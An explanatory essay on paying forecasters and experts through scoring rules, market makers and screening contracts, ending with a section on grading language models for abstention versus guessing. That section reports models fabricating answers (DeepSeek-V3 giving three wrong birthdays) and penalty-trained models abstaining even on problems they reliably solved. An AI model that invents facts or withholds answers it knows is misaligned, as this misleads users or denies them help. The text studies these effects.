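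The sponsor also has to know forecasters' starting belief to put the lowest point of the V in the right place, and can get it from past averages. A sponsor who doesn't know it can use the Brier score, which Li and colleagues prove is within a factor of 32 of the best rule that doesn't use this knowledge, though that guarantee is loose.

### Several tasks at once

Researchers developed the V-shaped rule because they wanted students to mark each other's work carefully and found that standard scoring rules gave them too little reason to do so.

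For example, a student might mark an essay against ten criteria, each equally likely to be met or not, with a 10% chance of learning the answer to each by reading carefully. The instructor has 1,000 points to award. If each criterion has its own V-shaped rule worth up to 100 points, careful reading raises the student's expected score by 50 points. If the instructor instead scores only the criterion the student is surest about, with all 1,000 points at stake, careful reading raises it by about 326, because the student has a 65% chance of learning at least one answer and needs only one. Li and colleagues prove that scoring n tasks separately can weaken the incentive by a factor proportional to n.

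This example assumes that one act of reading informs all ten answers. In a forecasting tournament, people usually have to research each question separately. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, give each task its own cost. For a yes/no question on which everyone starts at 50%, suppose that research costs c and has a chance s of revealing the answer, and otherwise reveals nothing. The smallest maximum payment that makes the research worthwhile is

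2c/s.

A sponsor can offer forecasters a prize for a correct answer, half the prize for "I don't know", and nothing for a wrong answer. If the research costs 50 dollars and has a 25% chance of success, the prize has to be 400 dollars, with 200 for "I don't know", for the forecaster to recover the cost on average. Halving the chance of success doubles both amounts, so hard questions need large prizes. Paying for "I don't know" stops forecasters from guessing, but it also rewards people who did no work, so an open contest would need a way to screen them out.

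A sponsor with a limited budget has to choose which tasks to pay for. If forecasters will probably succeed at many of them, Hartline and colleagues show that a simple method comes within a constant factor of the best result. The sponsor ranks the tasks by value per unit of cost, works down the list, and pays for each task separately up to an overall cap. When success is rarer, offering one prize for getting enough answers right can be better.

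### Research that takes weeks

All of these rules stay the same while the forecaster works. That can be a problem if research takes time, because the best incentive depends on what the forecaster currently believes.

An analyst checking whether a takeover will succeed might start at 50%, find nothing wrong in the first few weeks, and move to 80%. Another week of checking has a two-thirds chance of finding nothing, which would raise the estimate to 90%. Otherwise, the estimate would fall to 60%. Under a V-shaped rule with its lowest point at 50%, the extra week adds nothing to the analyst's expected pay, because the estimate stays above 50% either way. Moving the lowest point to 80% would make the week worth $83 in expected pay, out of a maximum payment of $1,000, but the sponsor can't see what the analyst believes.

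Li and Libgober (2023), in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, identify three cases in which a single fixed rule can get as much effort as any scheme that changes over time: a week without findings leaves the analyst's belief unchanged, a finding settles the question, or findings can point in only one direction. In other cases, the sponsor may get more work by asking for reports along the way and changing the rewards.

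If a sponsor raises the reward over time to keep a tired analyst going, the analyst could idle for a month and then collect the higher reward for reporting that nothing had turned up. The reward for reporting no findings therefore has to stay level or fall over time. But lowering it weakens the incentive to start, because the analyst expects smaller rewards later. Adjusting the reward over time is unlikely to be worthwhile for a short project, and Li and Libgober find that it achieves nothing when there are only two periods of work.

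### Paying for better decisions

A better Brier score may not help the sponsor. Suppose a company will earn a million dollars if a product launch succeeds and lose a million if it fails. The company thinks success has a 30% chance, so it plans not to launch.

A market study has a 40% chance of raising this probability to 60% and a 60% chance of lowering it to 10%. If the probability rises, the company launches and expects to make 200,000 dollars, so the study is worth 80,000 dollars. A second study would move the probability to 45% or 15%. The company won't launch in either case, so the second study is worth nothing to it. But that study still improves the expected Brier score by 0.0225, compared with 0.06 for the first, so a sponsor who pays for improvements in the Brier score would pay for both.

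In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) propose giving experts a fixed share of what the decision earns. An expert paid this way has no reason to carry out the second study. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite their earlier result that, among payments that encourage honest recommendations, only linear ones like this never lead experts to prefer irrelevant evidence to relevant evidence.

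If the company knows nothing about what research costs, the safest share for a single expert is half. The expert in the example then expects 40,000 dollars from the first study and will do it if it costs less. If the study is nearly free, the company overpays by almost 40,000 dollars. If it costs slightly more than 40,000, the expert won't do it, and the company misses a net gain of almost 40,000. Any other share makes one of these losses larger. With n experts, the safest share for each is 1/(n + 1), so three experts and the company would each get a quarter. A company that knows research is cheap compared with its value can offer much less.

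This scheme rewards good recommendations but not accurate probabilities. It also exposes experts to losses. The expert in the example owes half a million dollars if the launch goes ahead and fails. The scheme would suit a partner in a firm better than a volunteer in a tournament.

Tournament organisers can get some of the benefit by weighting questions, paying more per Brier point on those that affect important decisions. Each question's score stays proper because its weight is a constant. In the earlier example, a forecaster expected 36 times as much from a question about a film prize as from one about a central bank's interest rates. A sponsor who needs careful work on interest rates could make that question the more rewarding one by weighting it 40 times as heavily. Weighting doesn't distinguish useful from useless research on the same question, but it is easy to understand and doesn't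 require the sponsor to share any profits.

### Why the weights have to come first

It is tempting to wait and see which questions turned out to matter. But if a question's weight depends on its outcome, the score is no longer proper. Suppose the organiser multiplies the Brier score by a if the answer is yes and by b if it is no. A forecaster who believes p then gets the best expected score by reporting

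ap/(ap + b(1 − p)).

Suppose an organiser gives a question about whether a war will break out ten times the usual weight if the war happens, because everyone will then agree that the question was important. A forecaster who believes there is a 5% chance of war gets the best expected score by reporting 34%. Public attention has a similar effect when people look at forecasts only after a disaster, because those who always predict disaster then look better than they are.

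*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that weights can depend on the outcome even when the organiser didn't intend it. If a question asks whether something will happen within ten years, it can resolve yes next month, but it can't resolve no until the ten years are up. Forecasters who prefer money sooner will therefore care more about their score if the answer is yes. Suppose a forecaster values a dollar in ten years at 40 cents today, and sees a 20% chance of a breakthrough next month and no chance of one later. If the organiser pays as soon as the question resolves, the forecaster does best by reporting 38% rather than 20%.

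Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive. They conclude that existing forecasts probably overstate the chance that such events will happen early. Paying everyone on the same date would remove the difference in timing, but few people will work hard today for a payment in ten years. Hoga and Lehmann consider the problem inherently difficult.

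An organiser should therefore publish the weights before forecasting starts. If a question becomes more important later, the organiser can raise its weight for forecasts made from then on.

### Subsidising a market

A sponsor can also pay for information through a prediction market. In an ordinary market, traders profit only at each other's expense, so people with no special knowledge have good reason to stay away, and informed traders then have nobody to trade with. To solve this, the economist Robin Hanson proposed an automated market maker that always offers to trade and on average loses money to people who know more.

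In the log version, each trader in turn moves the market's probability and receives the log score of the new probability minus the log score of the old one, times an amount b that the sponsor chooses. Suppose b is 1,000 dollars and the market starts at 50%. One trader moves it to 70%, and a second then moves it to 90%. If the event happens, the first earns 1,000 × ln(0.7/0.5), or about 336 dollars, and the second earns about 251. If it doesn't, the first loses about 511 dollars and the second loses about 1,099.

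The intermediate probabilities cancel when these payments are added up, so the sponsor's total cost is

b × ln(final probability of what happened / starting probability of what happened).

Because the final probability can't exceed 1, a yes/no market that starts at 50% can cost the sponsor at most b × ln 2, or 693 dollars in this example, however many people trade. For a market with N possible answers that start out equally likely, the maximum cost is b × ln N.

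The sponsor's average cost depends on how much forecasters learn. If the price moves from 50% to a well-calibrated 90%, the sponsor pays 588 dollars nine times out of ten and receives 1,609 dollars the rest of the time, which averages to a cost of 368 dollars. If nobody learns anything and the price stays at 50%, the sponsor pays nothing. On a question that starts at 95%, the average cost can't exceed 199 dollars if the starting price is right, although the sponsor could lose up to 2,996 dollars if the unlikely answer came true.

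Copying the current price earns nothing in such a market, which removes the easiest way to collect points in a tournament. If two people find the same fact, only the first to trade on it gets paid. This saves the sponsor money but makes research riskier for the traders. Traders must also be able to cover their losses, so the market suits people with money to stake.

### Choosing questions that would change people's minds

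Many important questions won't resolve for decades, which makes it hard to reward anyone for answering them. A sponsor can instead pay for forecasts on questions that resolve sooner and whose answers would change people's views on the long-term ones.

A good indicator has to be reasonably likely to change people's forecasts noticeably. Suppose people give some distant event a 10% chance. One indicator has a 1% chance of happening and would raise that to 60%. Another is equally likely to raise it to 16% or lower it to 4%. The second is more informative, because the variance of the updated belief is about 0.0036, compared with 0.0025 for the first.

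To find questions that matter, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 21 specialists and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

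This result is promising, but the sample was very small. It also measures only what people expected to learn, and nobody will know whether they update as they said they would until the questions resolve. The comparison was fairly easy to win, since the platforms weren't trying to find informative indicators. The method took a lot of labour, with more than 20 interviews, so it makes sense mainly for topics a sponsor cares about a great deal.

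People also disagree about which questions are informative. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that people worried about AI ranked questions about alignment research highest, while sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A sponsor who consults only one group may pay for evidence that does not change the other group's views.

AI models could make the search cheaper. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each one, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a related question that would resolve within a particular 30-day period. The researchers define the value of a proposed question as

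H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀),

where q is the chance that its answer is yes, p is the current probability of the main event, and p₁ and p₀ are what that probability would become after a yes and a no. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50%. Apart from the choice of units, this is the expected improvement in the log score.

The proposed question resolves to only one of its two answers, so nobody can observe both p₁ and p₀. The researchers instead calculated the divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before the question resolved and the average price in the 24 hours after. The average of this divergence over many questions gives the right value.

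Models with greater general ability proposed more informative questions, with a correlation of 0.90. But even GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview only slightly beat a baseline that used random timing, and the weaker models had no statistically significant lead over it. The test may be harsh, because when traders anticipate an answer, the market will have moved before the 24-hour window opens. Since scores closely tracked general ability, newer models may well do better.

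### What an attempt is worth to other people

In the same study, questions from the higher-scoring models improved outside forecasters' predictions of the main event on average. A forecaster's work can therefore help other people in ways that the forecaster's own score doesn't measure.

Weak forecasts can be useful in the same way. Suppose 25 people each have an independent clue that points to the right answer 60% of the time, on a question that is otherwise a toss-up. Each honestly forecasts 60% or 40% and expects a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would get by forecasting 50%. But the majority will be right about 85% of the time, and someone who combined the clues correctly would expect a score of about 0.11. A contest that turned away anyone less than 70% sure would lose all of this information.

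The sponsor gets the benefit only by combining the forecasts well. Their simple average stays close to 50% and has an expected score of about 0.23, because averaging treats 25 separate clues as one. If all 25 people had read the same newspaper article, they would have only one clue between them, and a forecast close to 50% would be appropriate.

Paying each of the 25 people separately would also cost too much. At 1,000 dollars per Brier point, measured against a forecast of 50%, they would expect to earn 250 dollars in total, but the combined improvement is worth only 140 dollars at that rate. A market maker based on the Brier score would pay 140 dollars, because each trader earns only for what they add to the existing price. Late traders would earn little, which is appropriate if most of the information is already in the price.

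Forecasters can also learn from attempting hard questions. The beginner in the earlier example said 75% on hard questions and was right 60% of the time. After 40 such questions, they would expect 30 correct answers but typically get 24, a shortfall that chance alone would produce only about one time in forty. If the beginner then started saying 60%, their expected Brier score would improve by 0.0225 on every later question of this kind. At $1,000 per Brier point, that is worth $22.50 a question, so 100 more questions would repay up to $2,250 spent on the practice.

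That calculation assumes that people notice the pattern and correct it, and the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, appear to be particularly well calibrated, but they also have training and good models. Learning should be slow on questions that take years to resolve. A sponsor who wants beginners to improve can add practice questions that resolve within days, then show people how often they were right at each level of confidence.

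## Can a payment scheme turn away people who know nothing?

A payment large enough to attract honest forecasters with weak evidence, like the 200 dollars for "I don't know" in the earlier example, may also attract people with no evidence. Economists use the term "screening contract" for an offer that informed people accept and uninformed people refuse.

### An entry fee

Suppose everyone starts from the same public estimate that a bill has a 30% chance of passing. The sponsor charges 10 dollars to enter and pays 1,000 dollars for each Brier point by which a forecaster beats the 30% estimate. Forecasters who do worse than the estimate pay the sponsor at the same rate. Someone who believes the probability is p expects a profit, in dollars, of

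1,000 × (p − 0.3)² − 10.

| Forecaster's belief | Expected payment | Expected profit after the fee | Enters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 dollars | −10 dollars | No |
| 35% | 2.50 dollars | −7.50 dollars | No |
| 40% | 10 dollars | 0 dollars | Indifferent |
| 45% | 22.50 dollars | 12.50 dollars | Yes |
| 60% | 90 dollars | 80 dollars | Yes |

People who know only the public estimate stay away, because no report gives them an expected payment above zero. Unfortunately, the honest forecaster whose estimate is 35% also stays away. Lowering the fee to ten cents helps, because anyone who disagrees with the public estimate by more than one percentage point will then enter, while people who accept it still won't.

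People who accept the estimate may also enter if they can learn more. If some reading is equally likely to move a forecaster's probability to 10% or 50%, it adds 40 dollars to their expected payment, which covers the 10-dollar fee and up to 30 dollars' worth of work.

The fee doesn't deter people who wrongly think they know something. Someone who believes a rumour and puts the chance at 70% expects to make 150 dollars. If the true chance is 30%, they will lose 170 dollars on average, and the sponsor will get a bad forecast.

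### Why no contract works for every expert

In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) model an expert who either knows the probability of an event almost exactly or knows nothing about it. They proved that if informed experts will accept a contract whatever the probability is, uninformed experts will accept it too. This result seems to rule out screening altogether.

An uninformed expert is assumed to have no probability in mind and to consider only the worst case. Such a person accepts a contract only if they expect to do at least as well as by refusing, whatever the true probability is. Even people this cautious can be hard to deter, because they can protect themselves by choosing their answer at random.

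Olszewski and Sandroni give an example of a contract, shown here with its payments multiplied by 100 and expressed in dollars. An expert who says 50% gains 135 dollars if the event happens and loses 115 if it doesn't. One who says 49.9% loses about 115 dollars if it happens and gains about 135 if it doesn't. Either answer could be a bad bet for someone who knows nothing. But if they toss a coin to choose between the two answers, they gain about 10 dollars on average whether or not the event happens.

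The general proof uses a game in which Nature picks the true probability and the expert picks a report. Whatever probability Nature picks, the expert can profit by reporting it. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, then implies that some random mixture of reports is profitable on average against every probability. The result also holds when the sponsor can check the expert against a long series of outcomes, as long as payments are bounded.

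The same problem arises if uninformed people do have a probability in mind. A contract that is profitable for an expert who knows an event's chance is 40% looks just as profitable to someone who merely believes it is 40%.

The entry fee doesn't contradict the theorem, because it turns away some informed experts. Someone who has studied the bill for years and concluded that its chance is exactly 30% would lose 10 dollars by entering. To attract that person, the sponsor would have to replace the fee with a payment, and then anyone could report 30% and collect it.

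Losing this expert may not matter much. Olszewski and Peski point out in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* (2011) that the theorem requires a contract to be profitable even for experts whose forecasts wouldn't change the sponsor's decision. But when nobody enters, the sponsor can't tell whether the experts agree with the estimate or there are no experts.

### When no expert could agree with the public estimate

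A fee can sometimes deter uninformed people without deterring any informed expert. Suppose a machine part is either sound, with a 25% chance of failing this year, or cracked, with a 75% chance. Both conditions are equally likely, so the public estimate is 50%. An engineer who has inspected the part believes either 25% or 75%, and expects to earn 62.50 dollars at 1,000 dollars per Brier point. A fee of 30 dollars would deter someone who knows only the public estimate, but the engineer would still enter.

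*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) works out when this kind of screening is possible. Roughly, the set of probabilities that an expert might report must have a gap, like the one between 25% and 75% here. If some parts were half worn and had a 50% chance of failing, an engineer who discovered this would refuse to pay the fee. Babaioff and colleagues argue that the sponsor only needs to attract experts whose knowledge is valuable for the decision.

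The sponsor has to know that the gap exists, which is plausible for a machine part but less so for an election. The method also suits experts with definite knowledge better than those with weak evidence. An engineer who heard a suspicious noise and is 60% sure that the part is cracked would put the chance of failure at 55%. That forecast is worth only $2.50, so the $30 fee would keep this engineer out.

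### Paying uninformed experts to do no harm

A sponsor can also let uninformed people in and try to stop them from giving misleading answers. *At Least Do No Harm* (Sandroni, 2014) showed that this is possible even if the sponsor can judge the expert on only one outcome. Joshua Teitelbaum's review of the paper in Jotwell, an online law journal, uses the example of a company that wants to know whether the tax authorities will disallow a deduction. The company pays the expert a fixed amount, plus or minus the difference between the Brier scores of its own estimate and the expert's.

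Say the company estimates a 30% chance that the authorities will disallow the deduction, the fixed payment is 50 dollars, and a Brier point is worth 1,000 dollars. An expert who knows the chance is 60% expects to earn 140 dollars by reporting it. An uninformed expert can repeat the company's 30% and be sure of 50 dollars. If they say 60% instead and the authorities allow the deduction, they lose 220 dollars. An uninformed expert who considers only the worst case will therefore say 30%, and the company wastes 50 dollars but isn't misled.

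Unlike the entry fee, this contract is attractive to honest forecasters with weak evidence, since someone who believes 35% expects to receive 52.50 dollars. Its weakness is the assumption that uninformed people follow the worst-case rule. Teitelbaum calls this perhaps the strongest assumption behind the result, though he tends to think it is reasonable for a completely ignorant charlatan. But real charlatans often have hunches, and someone with a baseless belief of 70% who tries to maximise their expected payment will report 70%.

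If a sponsor makes many similar decisions, it can protect itself by dismissing bad advisers. Olszewski and Peski consider a contract under which the sponsor gives an expert a trial period, then dismisses them if its average results, after paying the expert, fall below what it would have achieved alone. While the expert is employed, the sponsor covers the cost of their time and pays them a small share of its gains. A sponsor patient enough to care only about long-run averages can do almost as well as if it knew from the start whether the expert was informed. A less patient sponsor has to be able to rehire an expert after a break.

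### Setting experts against each other

A rival's forecast can replace the public estimate. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, Barreras and Riascos (2016) propose paying each of two experts a small bonus, then adding the difference between their Brier scores to the better forecaster's payment and subtracting it from the other's. An informed expert always expects at least the bonus, because nobody can expect a better score than someone who reports the true probability.

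Suppose an uninformed expert thinks the true chance could be either 20% or 80%. Their safest answer is 50%. At 1,000 dollars per Brier point, that answer loses an average of 90 dollars to a rival who knows the truth. With a 10 dollar bonus, the worst case is an expected loss of 80 dollars, so an expert who considers only the worst case refuses. The formula in Barreras and Riascos's proof would set the bonus at 180 dollars, which is too high, but any bonus below 90 dollars would make this expert refuse.

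The contract deters uninformed experts only if they fear that the rival knows more. Barreras and Riascos acknowledge that if two uninformed experts both say 50%, each collects 10 dollars. An uninformed expert who weighs up the chances will enter if they think the rival has less than a one in nine chance of being informed. Two friends who agree to give the same answer can also collect the bonuses at no risk.

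Lagziel and Lehrer (2018) apply the same idea to fund managers in *Transferable Deposits as a Screening Mechanism*. Each manager puts down a deposit, and the investor divides the pooled deposits among the managers according to their relative performance. They compare this scheme to Warren Buffett's ten-year bet that an index fund would beat five hedge funds chosen by a money management firm. Buffett won: the index fund returned an average of 7.1% a year, and the hedge funds 2.2%.

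Their scheme attracts only the better manager, as long as nobody can more than double their money in a single period. Skilled managers who post a deposit give up the profit they could have made by investing it. If that profit exceeds 100%, winning a rival's deposit of the same size can't make up for the loss.

### When the expert can do research

The impossibility theorem assumes that experts won't learn anything new. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, show that screening becomes possible if informed experts can do research that uninformed people can't. They use a falsification contract, under which the expert receives a payment, names an outcome they say will not happen, and pays a penalty if it does.

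In their example, the payment is $250, the penalty is $600, and there are two possible outcomes. Someone who thinks the outcomes are equally likely and can't learn more will pay the penalty half the time and lose $50 on average. An expert who starts with the same belief can spend $50 on a test that is right 75% of the time. That lowers the chance of paying the penalty to 25%, so the expert makes $50 on average. Experts who already give one outcome at least a two-thirds chance expect to make at least $50 without the test.

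This contract turns away uninformed people who consider only the worst case, but not all uninformed people who rely on a probability estimate. Someone who wrongly feels 80% sure which outcome will happen expects to make 130 dollars. Among people who rely on an estimate, only those who put the chance of either outcome between about 42% and 58% will refuse.

Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (revised 2026) proves that no contract can attract every expert and also turn away all uninformed people, whatever they believe. An uninformed person could already hold any belief that an expert might reach through research. To turn away all uninformed people, a contract would have to be unprofitable at every one of those beliefs, so research couldn't make it profitable for an expert.

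The sponsor also needs to know roughly how much the research costs and how useful it is. If the test cost 200 dollars, the penalty would have to exceed 800 dollars before an expert whose estimate is 50% would buy the test. Even when the contract works, the sponsor learns only which outcome the expert considers less likely, not how likely the expert thinks it is.

### Free entry and prizes that can't be negative

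All of these contracts make some people pay when they forecast badly, but most public tournaments don't. Under Metaculus' competition rules, entry is free and a negative total score only means no prize, so people who know nothing risk only their time. Lagziel and Lehrer conclude that when payments can't be negative and people who stay out get nothing, a screening scheme has to include an entry fee.

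A sponsor can keep the incentives of the entry fee without charging anyone, but this is expensive. In the bill example, a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong loses 920 dollars, including the fee. To avoid collecting money from anyone, the sponsor would have to raise every payment by 920 dollars, including the payment to people who decline to enter. That is impossible in a contest open to the whole world, but it could work for an invited panel if the stakes were lower. At 10 dollars per Brier point, with a ten-cent fee, a panel of 20 people who all declined would cost 184 dollars.

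Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, prove that under any fee scheme without penalties, unskilled fund managers can earn at least as much per dollar of expected returns as the most skilled. An unskilled manager can add 10% to a year's returns by selling what amounts to insurance against an unlikely fall in the market. This has at least a 91% chance of working, but if it fails, the fund is wiped out. The manager has at least a 62% chance of succeeding five years in a row, and collects bonuses until the fund collapses. A forecaster who bluffs in a contest without penalties is in a similar position, although proper scores and many questions make bluffing much less likely to succeed.

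Uninformed entrants do less damage in a tournament with a fixed prize pool, because the sponsor pays the same total however many people enter. Any money they win by luck would otherwise have gone to better forecasters. Some organisers want inexperienced entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* invited newcomers to compete for a share of 10,000 dollars, and also allowed bot accounts. The only barrier to entering a free contest is the time it takes to make forecasts, and bots reduce that to almost nothing. Metaculus limits people to one entry each and by default doesn't give prizes to bots.

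A few contests make people pay for bad predictions. Numerai, a hedge fund that trades on predictions submitted by the public, lets entrants stake its cryptocurrency on their models. According to Numerai's *Staking* guide, the company pays out more of the currency for good scores and destroys part of the stake for bad ones. Staking is optional, and Numerai scores everyone the same way, but it gives unstaked models no weight in its trading. Beginners can therefore practise for free without affecting the fund's decisions.

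In rounds opened since 6 November 2026, Numerai still limits losses to 100% of an entrant's stake, while allowing gains of up to 200%. If a wild model were equally likely to score +200% or −200% before these limits applied, it would make an average profit of 50% of the stake. A cap on losses can therefore reward gambling again, although scores that extreme may be rare.

Some experimental evidence from lending suggests that deposits turn away people who are poor risks. In *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram ran a randomised trial that required some loan applicants to make a refundable cash deposit first. Fewer of these applicants took the loan, with riskier borrowers less likely to accept, and repayment improved substantially. Forecasters may respond differently, and a deposit would also exclude skilled people who can't spare the money. A tournament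 could avoid excluding them by keeping entry free and requiring a deposit only from people who want their forecasts to influence a decision, much as Numerai does.

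## When should a language model be rewarded for saying it does not know?

Developers have to penalize a language model's bad answers through grading, because the model can't pay an entry fee or lose a deposit. Most tests of language models instead give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention helps explain why models still produce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Under this grading, an answer with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of success. A model that guesses strangers' birthdays will be right about once in 365 attempts and will outscore a model that abstains. When the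 researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers compete for high scores on these benchmarks, so Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination will change much. They want the main benchmarks to penalise errors instead. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because the grading still rewards guessing over abstaining when the search fails.

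### The penalty that sets a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs k points. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − k(1 − p).

This is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). An examiner who wants answering to pay only above a confidence threshold t can set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

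k = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 30% sure | If 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

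Some school exams already deduct marks for errors, and candidates know this in advance. Kalai and colleagues want test prompts to do the same by stating the confidence threshold and the penalty. A single model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Without this information, a cautious model will do best under some penalties and a bold one under others.

### What a threshold costs on hard questions

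If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 hard questions correctly, right-or-wrong grading leads it to answer them all, getting about 300 right and 700 wrong. With a confidence threshold of 50% or more, it should answer none, and its users lose about 300 right answers.

Whether they are better off depends on what the 700 errors would have cost. If a right answer is worth b dollars and a wrong one does h dollars of harm, answering pays when the probability of being right exceeds

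h/(b + h).

A programmer who can quickly test a suggested repair might gain 100 dollars from one that works and lose 5 dollars' worth of time on one that doesn't. The right threshold is then about 5%, and the 1,000 attempts would be worth 26,500 dollars. For a pharmacist, the harm from a wrong dose may be 99 times the benefit of a right one, which puts the threshold at 99%.

Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties should ideally reflect real harms, but they think this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the prompt states them. That seems fair for a test but is riskier for training, because a model that learns not to answer when it is less than 75% confident will also hold back when errors would do little harm.

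An answer of "I don't know" also hides how confident the model is. With a 75% confidence threshold for answering, a model that is 74% sure and one that is 2% sure both say "I don't know", even though the first model's best guess could be useful. A developer can avoid this by rewarding models for stating a probability with each answer, but that has its own problems.

### How often current models guess

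The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which models may decline to answer. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is

wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. So the best models differ widely in what they do when they don't know a fact.

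The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8, its hallucination rate is 60%, but only 13% of its answers are wrong. If another gets 20 right, gets 16 wrong and declines 64, its rate is only 20%, but 44% of its answers are wrong. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero.

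A low rate is therefore good only if the model also gets plenty of questions right. If two models each answered half the questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would be right in 63% of its answers, and one with a rate of 4% in 96%. The first would score above zero with a penalty of 1 but below zero with a penalty of 3. The second would still score above zero with a penalty of 9.

### Training with a fixed penalty

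Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling its answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring kinds more frequent. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. They sampled several responses to each question and compared each one's reward with the group's average. They also trained comparison models with −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. When a group contains wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, the comparison models learn nothing from it because every response gets the same reward, while TruthRL makes abstaining more likely.

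They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models, on four sets of factual questions. The table shows averages from the tests in which the models could read retrieved documents.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
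| Qwen, before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Wei and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, so their 18.8% for Llama isn't comparable with figures from Artificial Analysis. It would be 34% by Artificial Analysis's definition.

For Llama, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by about 29 per 100 questions and right answers by about 8. If the model knew the same amount after either kind of training, roughly one in five of the withheld answers would have been right. Withholding them makes sense at a threshold of 50% but not at the programmer's 5%.

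Llama gave fewer right answers with TruthRL training than with the right-or-wrong reward, mainly on hard questions. On CRAG, the benchmark where it did best after TruthRL training, it answered 56.6% of questions correctly, compared with 60.3% with the right-or-wrong reward. On MuSiQue, where it did worst, it answered 15.0% correctly, compared with 26.1%, a drop of more than two fifths.

A fixed penalty for wrong answers also suits only one level of caution. When the TruthRL version of Llama answered, it was right about 70% of the time, which is enough to score above zero with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, it would score −12 per 100 questions, worse than a model that never answers.

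Raising the penalty for wrong answers in training can make a model abstain on easy questions too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with numerical answers, using several penalties. With low penalties, the model still answered most problems on which its chance of success had been below the threshold set by the penalty. At a penalty of about 9.4, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before. A penalty of about 2.9 worked somewhat better, with the model abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight and on 1% of the rest.

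A model that has become too cautious may also be slow to recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a simplified version of training in which a model's tendency to answer changes at a rate proportional to s(1 − s), where s is its probability of answering. This product is 0.25 when s is 50% and about 0.01 when s is 1%, so the tendency changes about 25 times more slowly in a model that almost never answers than in one that answers half the time.

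### Making the reward depend on difficulty

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, object that TruthRL gives the same reward for abstaining on every question, however hard it is. They sample eight responses to a question and calculate p, the share of the attempts that were right. They then derive a reward for abstaining of

1 − 2p.

Abstaining earns +0.8 when only a tenth of the attempts succeed, and −0.8 when nine tenths do.

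This doesn't protect attempts at hard questions, though it sounds like an allowance for difficulty. An attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining still scores higher exactly when p is below 50%, as in TruthRL. But the difference between the two scores doubles. At p = 10%, abstaining beats answering by 1.6 points instead of 0.8, so the incentive to abstain is stronger.

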